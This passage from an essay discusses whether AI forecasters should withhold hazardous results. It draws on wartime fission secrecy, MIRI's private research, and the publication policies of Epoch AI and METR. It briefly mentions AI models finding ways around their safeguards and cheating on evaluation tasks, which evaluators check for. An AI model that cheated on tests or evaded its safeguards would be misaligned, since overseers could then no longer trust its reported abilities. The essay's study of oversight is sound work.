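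Szilard had more success keeping research secret in 1940. Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbed very few neutrons, making it suitable for a reactor, and Columbia kept the result secret over Fermi's protests. German scientists later got the wrong result when they measured carbon's absorption, so they abandoned it for deuterium, which they never got enough of. Also in 1940, Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded American journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of scientists. The committee withheld the sensitive ones, circulated them privately, and planned to publish them later with their original dates so that physicists wouldn't lose credit. Within weeks, it controlled everything American physicists published on fission.

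Breit succeeded partly because the German army's advance through France had changed many scientists' minds about secrecy. He also needed cooperation only from journal editors, since physicists published through their journals. However, Ord reports that Soviet scientists noticed when prominent physicists' names disappeared from the journals, and concluded that the United States was working on a bomb.

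### Do AI forecasts fit the model?

As the model of the unilateralist's curse assumes, a forecaster can publish alone and can't take a publication back. Public data also allows many people to publish. Anyone can download Epoch's figures, fit a curve to them and post the result online without asking an editor. But if a result is that easy to reproduce, one careful forecaster who withholds it may delay its publication by only a few weeks.

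The model also treats publication as a single event that either happens or doesn't, so it fits the first published chart of a trend better than later ones.

A forecaster who finds something new in public data should wonder why nobody else has published it. Others may have missed it, or several may have noticed it and kept quiet. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that fission might produce a chain reaction and at first told no one. Bostrom and colleagues think other scientists may have done the same. Rotblat couldn't have known how many others had kept quiet, and a forecaster usually can't know either.

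Differences in goals are harder to fit into the model. Someone who wants powerful AI soon and someone who fears it could agree on every effect of a forecast but disagree about whether publishing it is good. The first person hasn't made an error that the second person's opinion could correct. A vote between them would be a political compromise that may be worthwhile, but the model gives no reason to expect the result to be closer to the truth.

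### Cotra's survey of safety researchers

In September 2023 Ajeya Cotra asked 47 fairly senior people who worked full-time on reducing extreme risks from AI whether a funding plan of hers would do more good than harm. She wanted to check that she wasn't about to fall victim to the unilateralist's curse. She worked at Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, and planned to invite proposals for better ways to measure what language models could do in the real world. She expected the work to lead to superhuman AI somewhat sooner, but thought the benefits outweighed this.

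Thirty of the 47 people replied. Eleven were positive, 14 leaned positive, four had no idea and one leaned negative. Even if all 17 people who didn't reply had been opposed, the 25 supporters would still have been a narrow majority. The respondents included Bostrom, who had helped develop the theory she was applying, and her husband, Christiano, whose evaluations team was not eligible for the money.

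Their first instincts were less favourable. Sixteen liked the idea and 11 felt torn, so some people came to support it only after thinking it over. Soares was one of the four who had no idea. Habryka leaned positive, provided the money didn't pay for much new research on making agents more capable. He thought that a $5 million run to train leading models on various games would be bad, but that projects costing under $1 million were probably good.

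One critic said an independent party should have designed and run the survey. Cotra had a lot of influence over funding in the field, chose the respondents herself, and began her request to them with "I want to launch". The survey was not anonymous, so a researcher who hoped for a grant might have hesitated to call her plan harmful. The critic took no position on the plan itself. Cotra had tried to include people from universities, AI companies, policy and different schools of thought, and invited respondents to suggest groups she had missed.

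Shared errors are another problem, which anonymity would not have fixed. Twenty-five respondents said their views were largely their own, but people who think for themselves can still be misled by the same evidence. If half the variance in their errors was common to all of them, the average of 30 opinions would be about as accurate as the average of two independent ones. The survey is good evidence that Cotra was not an outlier among her colleagues but much weaker evidence that they were right, and it included no one outside the field.

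A funder is well placed to hold such a vote, because a project that needs its money can't easily go ahead without it. Open Philanthropy launched the programme that November in two parts. It suspended the part on benchmarks in July 2024 to focus on other priorities, then invited proposals for further work on capability evaluations, with typical grants of $200,000 to $5 million. No later vote of this kind on AI forecasting seems to be public.

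### A proposed committee for withholding research

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a more formal procedure as part of a code for AI safety research. Researchers who wanted to withhold something hazardous would need approval from a committee that included an independent safety reviewer and usually an outside expert. The committee would describe who could misuse the material and how, estimate the harm, and set a date or condition for reconsidering. It would record the decision in a public log, signed by its members. Anyone could appeal to a second committee, at least half of whose members would have to be new.

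This procedure mainly protects against excessive secrecy. A committee meets only when somebody wants to withhold something, so researchers who see no danger, who are the source of the curse, would publish without consulting one. Each study would also have its own committee, so one group's decision to withhold a result would not bind another group that had found the same thing. Breit's committee avoided both problems because editors sent it every American paper on fission, whatever the authors thought of the risk.

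## Warnings whose reasons are withheld

People outside a secret can't examine the evidence behind a warning, whereas the scientists on Breit's committee could read a paper before deciding to withhold it. Suppose a researcher warns that dangerous AI is only a few years away but refuses to explain why, because the explanation would help someone build it. The researcher may have strong evidence, may have made a mistake that a colleague would quickly catch, or may be trying to raise money, and outsiders would hear the same warning in each case. Banks faced a milder version of this problem in December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI reported weaknesses in cryptography without naming an affected algorithm.

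### Taylor's essay and the replies to it

From 2015 to 2017, Jessica Taylor was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Soares led. In 2019 she published an online essay about an unnamed AI organisation that expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, within 20 years. The organisation kept many of its reasons secret so as not to bring AGI closer. A colleague of Taylor's called this a really good lie, because nobody could disprove it. Taylor described the growing belief in short timelines as a scam, though she thought most of the people spreading it had deceived themselves.

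Her evidence was mainly about incentives. In 2009, Henry Markram predicted that his Human Brain Project would simulate a human brain within ten years. The project received €1.3 billion from the European Union but never produced the simulation. Fear of foreign rivals can also help raise money. Japan's Fifth Generation project, launched in 1982, alarmed the American computer industry and helped prompt a large US defence programme to develop intelligent machines. The Japanese project missed many of its goals, and some American computer scientists later said privately that colleagues had perhaps overstated the threat to win government support.

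These examples show that people have an incentive to exaggerate, but not how often they do it. Markram also made his prediction in a public talk, so openness didn't protect his funders. Taylor chose not to cover the technical arguments, partly because she had little to add to existing criticism of deep learning. AI has since advanced so quickly that "within 20 years" no longer looks like an exaggeration. That counts against her scepticism about timelines, but it doesn't show that anyone in 2019 had good secret reasons, since people can be right by luck or from public evidence.

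One commenter objected to calling honest but biased reasoning a scam. Another, a MIRI employee writing in a personal capacity, defended secrecy. The employee gave the example of someone who expects AGI soon because two technologies would fit together neatly. Announcing this might lead somebody to combine them. The employee thought physicists had similarly been sensible not to debate openly whether nuclear weapons were possible, but admitted that a researcher who kept quiet might never find out if others had already tried the combination and failed.

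The history of fission supports this comparison up to a point, since the French team's paper did alert Britain and Germany. But when Szilard helped write a letter warning President Roosevelt of the danger, the letter included the reasons. Signed by Albert Einstein in August 1939, it explained that a chain reaction in uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible.

A third commenter suggested publishing a timeline and saying roughly how much of it came from private technical views and how much from general considerations, such as how similar forecasts had turned out. The forecaster would explain only the general considerations. Without public discussion, the commenter argued, safety researchers would plan around the wrong dates and waste time reconstructing each other's arguments. The commenter added that forecasting is so difficult that a secret reason is probably wrong, and so less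 dangerous to share. That is only partly reassuring, because al-Zawahiri became interested in biological weapons after hearing false claims.

Taylor accepted secrecy for some technical details, but not for strategy. She also suggested that someone whose reason was dangerous to share could show it to a third person whom both sides trusted.

### MIRI's experiment with private research

Some of the discussion of Taylor's essay turned to MIRI, which had changed its own policy the previous November. In MIRI's *2018 update* (2018), Soares announced that the organisation would keep most of its results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety.

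MIRI was looking for basic concepts that would make it possible to align AI, and Soares couldn't predict what else those concepts might do. They might resemble interval arithmetic, which tracks rounding errors but doesn't make any calculation faster. In that case MIRI should publish them widely. Or they might resemble probability theory, which can't identify a cat in a photograph but helped people invent the systems that can. Researchers who worried about this tended to shy away from new ideas before checking whether the ideas were dangerous. They reported that they could think more freely in closed meetings.

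Soares's other reasons had little to do with danger. Writing up half-formed ideas took time, and few people outside MIRI used them. Outsiders therefore couldn't infer much from MIRI's decision to keep something private. He also noted that MIRI's staff disagreed about timelines, and that publication was less risky if AGI was near, because MIRI's ideas would have little time to influence it. By that reasoning, people confident that AGI is coming soon have a weaker case for hiding slow theoretical research.

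He acknowledged that the policy would make it harder to work with outside researchers, and called this a real drawback. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) quoted Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, who thought the policy was useful if only because it "generates data for the community" about the consequences.

Some of those consequences had begun before the announcement. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, Taylor recalls that in about 2017 MIRI told researchers not to ask what their colleagues were working on, in case someone had to reveal that they were on a secret project. She also says people discouraged her from writing a blog post estimating when AGI would arrive, arguing that serious public discussion of the question would speed AGI up. Soares instead remembered the secrecy rules as the result of long arguments among researchers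 who wanted privacy for their own projects. Taylor later corrected several details of her account but maintained that she had heard the rule announced at a meeting and had complained about it.

Thomas Kwa, who later led METR's time-horizon study, joined a small MIRI team in September 2022 with Soares as its adviser. *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023), an online dialogue, describes how secrecy affected the team. Soares kept most of his detailed thinking from them because it was too close to ideas for making AI more capable. They needed his approval to share what he did tell them outside the group. Before telling an outsider anything, the team had to work out which of its ideas came from his, so they mostly kept quiet. When they finally talked to one outside researcher, he pointed out enough problems that Kwa would have left the project sooner if he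 had heard them earlier. Soares said the agreement he had made allowed the team's leader to use his own judgement about what to share.

Kwa later estimated a 15% chance that the team's way of thinking would help AI developers. Assuming it would help, he thought it had a 15% chance of reaching them if the team was careful and a 50% chance if the team talked to many people. Multiplying these gives a risk of about 2% with caution and 7.5% without, so caution removed roughly five percentage points of risk but also deprived the team of most outside criticism. Kwa stressed that every number was very rough, and that 10% and 1% are hard to tell apart for claims like these.

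MIRI may have lost less criticism through secrecy than this suggests, since only a handful of outsiders, including Christiano, had engaged closely with its work when it was public. Kwa thought a team could work openly until it produced impressive results and then go private. Defenders of MIRI's approach worried that researchers might recognize a dangerous result only when it was too late to keep it secret.

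MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported that the private research Soares had been most excited about had "largely failed". Most of MIRI's other work stayed private by default. In a 2024 strategy update, MIRI said it would now concentrate on policy and communications, and that candour was generally a good default. The update even included a poll of its researchers, whose median forecast for AGI was nine years. The 2018 policy seems to have lapsed without a formal repeal.

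Donors were still asking about MIRI's secret research during its 2025 fundraiser. One wanted to know at least how many hours had gone into each project, what kind of project it was and whether it was still active. A MIRI employee replied that MIRI preferred to stay flexible, and that fear of speeding up AI wasn't why it withheld complete lists of its work. The employee thought the failed research had been the right bet, although it had produced essentially nothing. The experiment generated less data than Clark might have hoped, because outsiders still can't tell whether the failed research contained anything worth hiding.

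### How much an unexplained warning should change a listener's mind

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that strong evidence of imminent danger exists. An insider will give a warning 80% of the time if it does and, out of error or self-interest, 40% of the time if it doesn't. In 1,000 such situations, strong evidence exists in 100 and leads to 80 warnings, while the other 900 lead to 360. Only 80 of the 440 warnings have strong evidence behind them, so a warning should raise the listener's belief from 10% to about 18%.

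If some form of checking cut the rate of false warnings to 5%, those 900 situations would produce only 45. Strong evidence would then support 80 of 125 warnings, or 64%. The table also includes two less favorable possibilities.

| Situation | Warnings when evidence is strong | Warnings when it isn't | Belief after a warning | Belief after no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 80% | 40% | 18% | 4% |
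| Checking stops most false warnings | 80% | 5% | 64% | 2% |
| Checking also deters half of the real warnings | 40% | 5% | 47% | 7% |
| Insiders benefit from warning whatever they know | 80% | 80% | 10% | 10% |

The third case could arise if people with a truly dangerous secret refused to show it to a checker. In the last case, listeners learn nothing from a warning. They could cause this by rewarding every unexplained warning with money or attention.

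Even an 18% chance can be enough to act on. The MIRI employee who replied to Taylor gave the example that a 5% chance of having Lyme disease justifies doing something about it, because delay is so harmful. If a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent an $8 million loss, it is worthwhile when the chance of the loss is above 12.5%. The warning in the first row would therefore justify paying for the precaution, even though the warning is probably false. The employee also pointed out that people who plan for AGI within ten years may only think it possible, and that others easily mistake their planning for a prediction.

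Several warnings are more persuasive than one, but only if they are independent. Three independent insiders, each as unreliable as the one in the first row, would raise the listener's belief to 47%. If all three were repeating a fourth person's claim, the listener's belief should stay at 18%. Taylor recalled an attendee at a 2017 conference remarking on a "short timelines bug" that was going around, apparently because one prominent researcher was persuading people that AGI was 5 to 15 years away.

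### Checking a reason without publishing it

A warner can prove that a reason existed on a certain date with a cryptographic commitment. The warner writes the reason down, adds a long random string, and runs the text through a hash function, a calculation that turns any document into a short fingerprint. The warner publishes only the fingerprint. Once it is safe, the warner releases the full text, and anyone can repeat the calculation and check that the fingerprints match. Without the random string, readers could sometimes guess the contents. If the text were just a year, they could hash every year this century and find the match almost instantly. The idea is much older than computers. Robert Hooke published his law of springs as an anagram in 1676 and revealed the solution two years later.

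A commitment doesn't help someone who has to decide today, and it doesn't show that the reason is any good. A dishonest forecaster could also publish ten fingerprints, one for each year from 2027 to 2036, and open only the one that turned out to be right. Preventing this would require forecasters to list all their commitments publicly and promise to open every one.

Short-term predictions can help sooner. Suppose someone with inside knowledge gets surprising predictions right 60% of the time, and everyone else gets them right 30% of the time. If the warner then gets four out of five right, the listener's belief that the warner has inside knowledge should rise from 18% to 67%. The predictions have to follow from the secret reason, because someone may be good at predicting next year's test scores and still be wrong about AGI. A precise prediction can also give away the secret, since rivals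 may ask what would have to be true for it to come out right.

A bet shows that the warner is sincere, or at least willing to pay to look sincere. An organisation that expects its warning to bring in $5 million in donations would still come out ahead if it lost a $10,000 bet. If the bet is about a catastrophe, the winner might not be alive to collect, so the sceptic can pay first. For example, the sceptic might give the warner $1,000 now, and the warner would repay $3,000 in 2036 if the catastrophe hadn't happened. Even then, listeners learn only how confident the warner is.

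As Taylor proposed, a trusted reviewer can judge the reason itself. The main difficulty is who chooses the reviewer. Suppose each reviewer has a 10% chance of approving a weak argument. A warner who quietly tries five reviewers and names only one who approved will get a weak argument through 41% of the time, which is about the same as the false-warning rate with no checking. The listener should therefore choose the reviewer, or at least know the name before the review begins.

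Every reviewer is another person who could leak the secret. The AI safety company Conjecture calculated for its own staff that if each person has a 95% chance of keeping a secret, the chance that 30 people all keep it is 21%. At the same rate, the chance for three reviewers would be 86%.

Zero-knowledge proofs avoid the need for trust, but they work only for certain kinds of claim. For example, you can prove to a colour-blind friend that two balls are different colours. The friend hides the balls behind their back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again, and you say whether they were swapped. Someone who couldn't see a difference would guess right 20 times in a row only about once in a million attempts. After enough correct answers, the friend is convinced that the colours differ without learning which ball is which colour.

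Cryptographers have similar methods for mathematical statements and computer programs. In principle, a company could use one to prove that a secret model had achieved a certain score on an agreed test, though rivals would still learn from the proof that the score was achievable. These methods couldn't prove that AGI will arrive by 2030, because no calculation can check that claim.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

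The closest equivalents to Taylor's trusted third person appeared in late 2026. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study AI systems. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

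If METR warned that an unreleased model was dangerous but had to leave out some details, readers wouldn't know the full reason, but the warning would come from people who had seen the evidence and weren't selling the model. The companies also named their evaluators in advance, so they can't quietly replace a critical reviewer with a friendlier one. METR isn't fully independent, since it needs the companies' permission for access and has accepted free computing credits from them.

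Evaluators can also check companies' reassurances, which often come without full reasons too. Readers will be reassured if an evaluator with inside access reports no serious problem, but this is justified only if the evaluator was free to report one. It is therefore important for readers to see where a company has removed something, so that they at least know to ask questions. Delays matter too, because a report published three months late may describe a model that newer ones have already overtaken.

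These arrangements work better for claims about existing models than for timelines. An evaluator can confirm that a model has found a way around its safeguards, or that AI is speeding up a company's research. If a company's forecast for 2030 depends on unpublished results, the evaluator can confirm the results but still has to judge the forecast, as any other forecaster would.

### What silence can reveal

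In 1940 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov helped discover that uranium atoms sometimes split spontaneously, and he expected physicists abroad to respond. In early 1942, while serving in the air force, he looked through foreign journals in a university library in Voronezh and found no response. The leading American physicists had stopped publishing on fission. Flerov concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. Breit's committee had kept the physicists' results out of the journals, but Flerov could tell from their absence how important the subject had become.

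Flerov's letter may not have made much difference, because Soviet spies were also reporting on the British and American work. But his reasoning was sound, because he knew how much those physicists normally published. If a laboratory averages six papers a year on a subject and they appear at random times, a year with none will happen by chance only about once in 400 years. If it averages one paper a year, more than a third of years will have none, so a year without papers is very weak evidence of secrecy.

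If an organisation keeps everything private by default, its silence reveals less, because outsiders can't tell whether an unpublished result is dangerous or just dull. MIRI's alleged rule against asking about colleagues' work would have had a similar effect inside the organisation. Taylor thought the rule went too far, since it concealed only who was on a secret project, which wouldn't teach anyone much about AI. She would have let people say they were working on something secret without saying what it was.

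Outsiders can also infer a secret that doesn't exist. According to one reply to Taylor, Soviet officials saw that the American Space Shuttle would not save money, despite US claims, so they assumed it had a hidden purpose and built their own shuttle to avoid being left behind. An unexplained warning about AI could similarly lead a rival company or government to start looking for whatever had frightened the insiders, even if the insiders were mistaken.

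Withholding a result is especially revealing when a forecaster publishes regularly. If METR released a time horizon for every leading model and then skipped one, rivals would wonder why. A group that might need to withhold a result would reveal less by doing so if it had never published on a predictable schedule.

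## How forecasting and trend-research groups decide what to release

METR publishes scores irregularly, so a missing score reveals less than it would on a regular schedule. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists several well-known models without published scores, including GPT-5.5, and explains that the organisation can't promise to test everything. METR's rule is to publish an estimate once the model is public and METR is confident in the estimate. Most groups that forecast AI have no written rule this definite, so outsiders have to infer their practice from individual decisions.

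### Choices between full release and silence

Publication isn't all or nothing, as Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, point out to AI companies. A company can choose what to share, with whom and when. Forecasters have much the same choices:

- Delaying a result gives defenders time to prepare, but results about AI soon go out of date.
- Publishing only totals or averages hides which company is ahead, which may be what a regulator most wants to know.
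- Leaving out the methods makes a result harder to copy, and also harder to check.
- Sending a result privately to a few people works only if the researchers know who needs it.
- A duller title or a less striking chart may attract less attention, though a journalist can always add a livelier one, as The Economist did with "The blessings of scale".
- Not doing the project leaves nothing to leak, but the researchers never find out whether they were right to worry.

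Wasil and colleagues also recommend that AI companies set up review boards for catastrophic risks and store sensitive findings in private, time-stamped repositories. The time stamps would let researchers prove that they had found something first. Breit promised physicists similar protection in 1940.

Wasil and colleagues share Gregory Lewis's concern that publication is irreversible. This is a weaker reason to withhold forecasts than to withhold most other hazardous information, because waiting too long to publish a forecast is also irreversible. A pathogen's genome will be just as informative in five years, but a forecast for 2027 is no use to planners if it comes out in 2028.

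### Epoch's objection procedure in 2022

In June 2022, Jaime Sevilla described how Epoch decided what to publish, in reply to a question from ofer. Staff announced that they intended to publish a paper or blog post, and any colleague could object. They discussed the objection and held the work back if they concluded that the harm outweighed the benefits. If they couldn't agree, they asked some trusted partners for advice. They shared some of the unpublished work privately, deciding case by case.

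A single objection could start a discussion but couldn't block a publication, so the procedure largely avoided the problem of giving each person a veto. It protected less against shared mistakes, because the people entitled to object had all chosen to work on AI trends and Epoch chose the outsiders it consulted.

Someone then asked how often staff had objected. Sevilla recalled three in-depth discussions, none of which led to a substantive change. But he also recalled at least three cases when the team dropped a project, or cut information from an article, because it might not want to draw attention to the topic. He thought Epoch was generally good at spotting controversial material early and presenting it less conspicuously.

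So the formal procedure hadn't stopped anything. Researchers had held back earlier, using their own judgement about which projects to start. Outsiders can't easily assess that judgement, because a project that never starts leaves no draft to examine. Sevilla was also speaking from memory about a small team that had only just announced itself, and he didn't name the topics.

One reader downvoted the question, arguing that an organisation with secret projects might have to lie about them, but later withdrew the vote. Sevilla's answer suggests that the worry was excessive, since he gave a rough count and a general reason without revealing what Epoch had left out.

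He also defended openness more broadly. He wished that people in general, and especially in AI, thought more about how publications can do harm, but he believed that within effective altruism and AI safety "the pendulum has swung too far" towards secrecy. He doubted that talk of scaling would sway the major companies, and he thought that people working on safety needed the best guesses of those who spent the most time on these questions. He still thought Epoch had to be careful.

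His point about the major companies doesn't cover newcomers, who matter most to the attention-hazard argument. The experience of Kwa's team at MIRI suggests that his point about safety researchers is stronger.

### What Epoch publishes now

Sevilla later described a different test in Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025). The organisation would continue with projects that sped AI up or slowed it down, provided that their main purpose was to improve public understanding. He wrote that it was neutral on whether advancing AI would benefit society, because its staff disagreed. He acknowledged that some of its work might advance the technology, including FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that OpenAI had commissioned, and its research on scaling laws.

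In 2022 Epoch considered whether a publication would do more harm than good. Under its 2025 test, Epoch judges a project by its purpose, so a project could pass even if it did more harm than good. Epoch may still weigh harms internally, but it isn't clear whether staff still use the objection procedure. Neither Sevilla's 2025 statement nor Epoch AI's *Our funding*, which sets out its current criteria for choosing partners, mentions the procedure.

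Sevilla's main argument for publishing was that a few insiders hold most information about AI by default, while policymakers, journalists and other industries see only part of it, and late. Epoch AI therefore offers its data free, under a licence that lets anyone reuse it, even commercially, if they give credit. The files cover AI models, chip sales, the finances of AI companies and how much computing power each leading developer uses. One file lists models trained on biological data and the compute used to train them.

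Some of this research began as work for clients. Sentinel Bio, a charity that funds work on preventing pandemics, paid Epoch to analyse AI models trained on biological sequences. Epoch gave the charity a short private report on its strategic questions and released the data to everyone, saying that public data advanced Epoch's mission. This division does not seem intended to keep hazardous material from attackers, since the data might help them more than the private advice would.

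Epoch AI also advises investors. It lists research on trends in reinforcement learning for Sequoia Capital Global Equities in 2025, and consultations for a division of the hedge fund Bridgewater. Whether sharing research privately is safer than publishing it depends on who receives it. A confidential briefing for an investment firm could speed up AI more than a public chart, because the firm can act on it before others do, and critics can't object to something they haven't seen.

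Epoch invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares. It argues that any gains would give it more money in the situations where its work matters most. The investments, which it discloses, also give it a small financial interest in other people's enthusiasm for AI.

#### A public map of data centres

Epoch AI's most sensitive public data may be its free database of large American data centres. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) announced the database with 13 sites, which together held about 15% of the AI computing power that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. Researchers find cooling equipment in satellite images, use it to estimate how much power a site can use, and check the result against permits and company statements. They then estimate the site's cost, its computing power and when each stage will open. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden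 Datacenters* quotes a note that 110,000 Nvidia chips were running at one site, an inference based on connected turbines and Elon Musk's tweets.

Such a list might help a saboteur by shortening the search, as Bostrom argued. The announcement doesn't cover this possibility. A hostile government would gain little because it has its own satellites, and the companies can't hide chillers of that size. A less capable attacker might gain more, though the largest sites are already in the news.

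Because the database is public, if AI companies or governments agreed to limit computing power, each side could also use it to check the other's buildings without relying on its word. Satellite data doesn't reveal what the chips are doing, but it is much harder to fake than a company's own report.

### From ARC Evals' redactions to METR's scores

METR was more secretive in August 2023, when it was still called ARC Evals. It left the transcripts and its more detailed accounts of the agents' strengths and weaknesses out of its report on agents built from GPT-4 and Claude. ARC Evals' *Managing risks of our own work* explains why.

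Toran Bruce Richards had already told the team that a description of its tests in OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4 inspired him to create Auto-GPT, a program that lets a language model pursue a goal by setting itself one step after another. Somebody else then used Auto-GPT to make ChaosGPT, the agent instructed to destroy humanity.

This evidence of influence is unusually direct because it comes from the person who was influenced. But it doesn't show that publishing the work made much difference. ARC Evals thought a similar project would soon have appeared anyway, partly because other developers had built LangChain, a toolkit for such programs, before ARC Evals published its work.

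ARC Evals' best guess was that a fuller report would have reduced risk. It also guessed that most people with a stake in the decision would have approved, so publishing would not have been unduly unilateral, though it admitted that it could have checked this more carefully. But some of the people who reviewed a draft for risks had significant concerns about releasing more, and ARC Evals decided to be cautious for the time being. Bostrom and colleagues' advice to follow an imagined vote would have favoured publishing, whereas ARC Evals gave a worried minority something close to a temporary veto.

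Safety researchers could ask to see the redacted material, and ARC Evals planned to share some of it with AI companies and policymakers. Those companies were also best able to use it to build better agents. The redactions therefore mainly kept the material from hobbyists and small firms. That is reasonable if the danger is another Auto-GPT, but it does little to slow the leading developers.

The report also showed how many agents had completed each task, but not which agents. One reader worried that companies would compete for the best result, and a team member replied that presenting the results this way made models harder to compare.

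METR now publishes a separate score for each named model, along with its analysis code and raw data. Its agents are also public, according to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026). METR says its mission is to "discover and publish evidence" about AI's capabilities and risks. It still keeps many of its tasks private, largely to keep the benchmark a fair test, as one METR researcher explained in an online discussion.

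#### Does the chart help cause the trend?

METR doesn't seem to have published an official explanation for the change, but the same researcher, speaking only personally, gave a reason in reply to a reader. The reader had complained that long, independent software work was about the last ability companies should be competing to improve, because it could help AI improve itself. The researcher replied that companies already believed in self-improving AI and were aiming for it, but the public didn't believe in it, and that publishing the trend told the public what the companies already thought.

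The researcher also described what would be happening if the chart's main effect were to attract investment in self-improvement. Companies would be asking METR how to make their models better agents, large customers would be choosing models by time horizon, and leaked company plans would include targets such as a 16-hour horizon by the second quarter. The researcher evidently didn't think any of this was happening.

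It is a good test, but METR can observe only part of it. A frontier developer has its own experts on agents, so it doesn't need to consult METR, and its plans may not leak. The rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic over their scores suggests that at least some of the competition the reader feared is happening. But a commenter who appeared to work at a frontier developer said the company had its own reasons to care about long tasks, unrelated to METR's benchmark.

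A contributor to METR's task set disagrees with the researcher. *Measuring is not enough anymore* compares the time horizon to Moore's Law, the prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would double about every two years. Chipmakers invested enough to keep up with the curve because they would otherwise have fallen behind, which helped make the prediction true. The author believes that time-horizon work has the same effect in AI and, though unsure, that it increases existential risk overall. The argument holds even if companies don't train their models on METR's tasks or aim for a high score.

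The METR researcher accepted that Moore's Law had probably sped up chipmaking, because firms could plan for the next generation of chips, but thought it was much harder to plan for the next time horizon. A new chip factory needs machines and materials from many suppliers, and a shared forecast helps them all be ready at the same time. An AI developer doesn't need its suppliers to agree on a time horizon. But a company can fear falling behind even without a shared forecast, and a regularly updated chart of its rivals' scores could add to that fear.

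METR has made some effort to reduce the pressure. The researcher said METR doesn't colour the models by company or publish a ranking, and that it discusses risks and adds caveats. These precautions are modest, because anyone can sort the published scores into a ranking within minutes. METR could also release scores less often, seek less publicity or deliberately make a worse benchmark. The researcher didn't find any of these options appealing at present but thought that might change.

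### Confidentiality, quality control and funders' terms

Much of what METR withholds is AI companies' confidential information rather than information that could endanger the public. The companies give METR access to unreleased models, and it protects their secrets with six levels of confidentiality. Staff refer to each unreleased model by a codename such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers testing it can see its output. Staff are also careful about confirming that METR has no access to a model, because outsiders could then work out by elimination which ones it does have.

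Some of these precautions restrict forecasting. METR warns staff about forecasting on public prediction markets when they may have inside knowledge. It also asks them not to claim, outside official statements, that no company has a model close to a given ability. Someone at METR who has tested an unreleased model may be able to predict the next few months better than almost anyone outside the companies, but can't share that forecast with the public. The effect on the public is the same as if METR had withheld the forecast because it was hazardous.

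Other delays come from quality control. METR needs at least one to two weeks to test a model, partly because people have to check whether the model cheated. In March 2026 it corrected a statistical mistake that affected its published scores, and in May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Readers who see only that a number is missing can't tell whether the forecaster doubted its accuracy or thought publishing it would be hazardous.

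Funding can also restrict publication. Epoch AI prefers projects with public results but makes exceptions, for example when it advises governments on sensitive topics. It now asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything publishable, which was not among the criteria Sevilla set out in 2025. Epoch AI was then considering whether to test unreleased models for AI companies, and worried that confidentiality agreements would prevent it from sharing what it learned. METR accepts no money from AI companies, but its access comes with conditions, as it does for the evaluators whose reports companies can redact.

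*We are committed to transparency* sets out when FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, may withhold a result. It may do so to prevent a clear harm to safety, such as the disclosure of a flaw before anyone has fixed it, but not to spare a particular company competitive harm. FAR.AI has also turned down contracts that restricted its right to publish. A trend researcher would find the rule harder to apply, because the harm from a forecast is seldom clear and nobody can fix a forecast the way a company fixes a flaw.

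### Decisions by other forecasters

In September 2020, Ajeya Cotra shared a draft of her report on AI timelines, Open Philanthropy's best-known forecast, on LessWrong. She asked readers not to spread it widely in simplified form, such as by posting its main charts on social media, because its conclusions weren't yet Open Philanthropy's official view and the report might contain errors. Anyone could read the draft, so the restriction depended entirely on readers' goodwill. The restriction would also have reduced attention to the forecast, but Cotra didn't give that as a reason.

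Metaculus, a public forecasting website, tells question writers in its guidelines not to ask when a particular person will die, and to avoid questions that would reward somebody for doing something illegal or harmful to change the result. The concern is that a question may give someone a motive to bring about the outcome. The guidelines clearly allow a question about when AI will reach human level, even if the answers might attract investors.

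In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, asked specialists in biological risk how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. Their median answer, which the institute published, was 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a team of expert virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Although these figures don't describe a method, an attacker might learn from them that experts expect AI to help, which is the kind of hint that interested al-Zawahiri.

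AI Impacts and the AI Futures Project also publish their main forecasts openly. AI Impacts surveys AI researchers about timelines, and the AI Futures Project put all of AI 2027 online. Neither group seems to have a public written policy on information hazards.

| Group | Rule or documented decision | Main reason for any restriction | Written policy on information hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | In 2022, any staff member could object before publication; now it prefers public release, with exceptions for some clients | Hazards in 2022; confidentiality in current criteria | Sevilla described one in 2022; no current version found |
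| METR | Withheld transcripts and agent details in 2023; now publishes a reliable score once a model is public | Hazards in 2023; quality and confidentiality now | Explanation for the 2023 report only; no current policy found |
| FAR.AI (for comparison) | May withhold a result to prevent clear safety harms, but not to protect a company | Hazards | Yes, a brief one |
| Open Philanthropy | Asked readers not to spread its 2020 draft widely | Quality control | None found |
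| Metaculus | Discourages questions that would reward harmful acts | Motives that a question may create | None found that covers AI forecasts |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Published experts' probabilities of a human-caused epidemic | None known | None found |
| AI Futures Project | Published AI 2027 in full | None known | None found |
| AI Impacts | Publishes the results of its surveys | None known | None found |

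## Mechanize and the move of forecasting researchers into AI automation

None of these policies restricts where a researcher can work next. In April 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all human work. The three had worked together at Epoch on the correction to DeepMind's scaling law.

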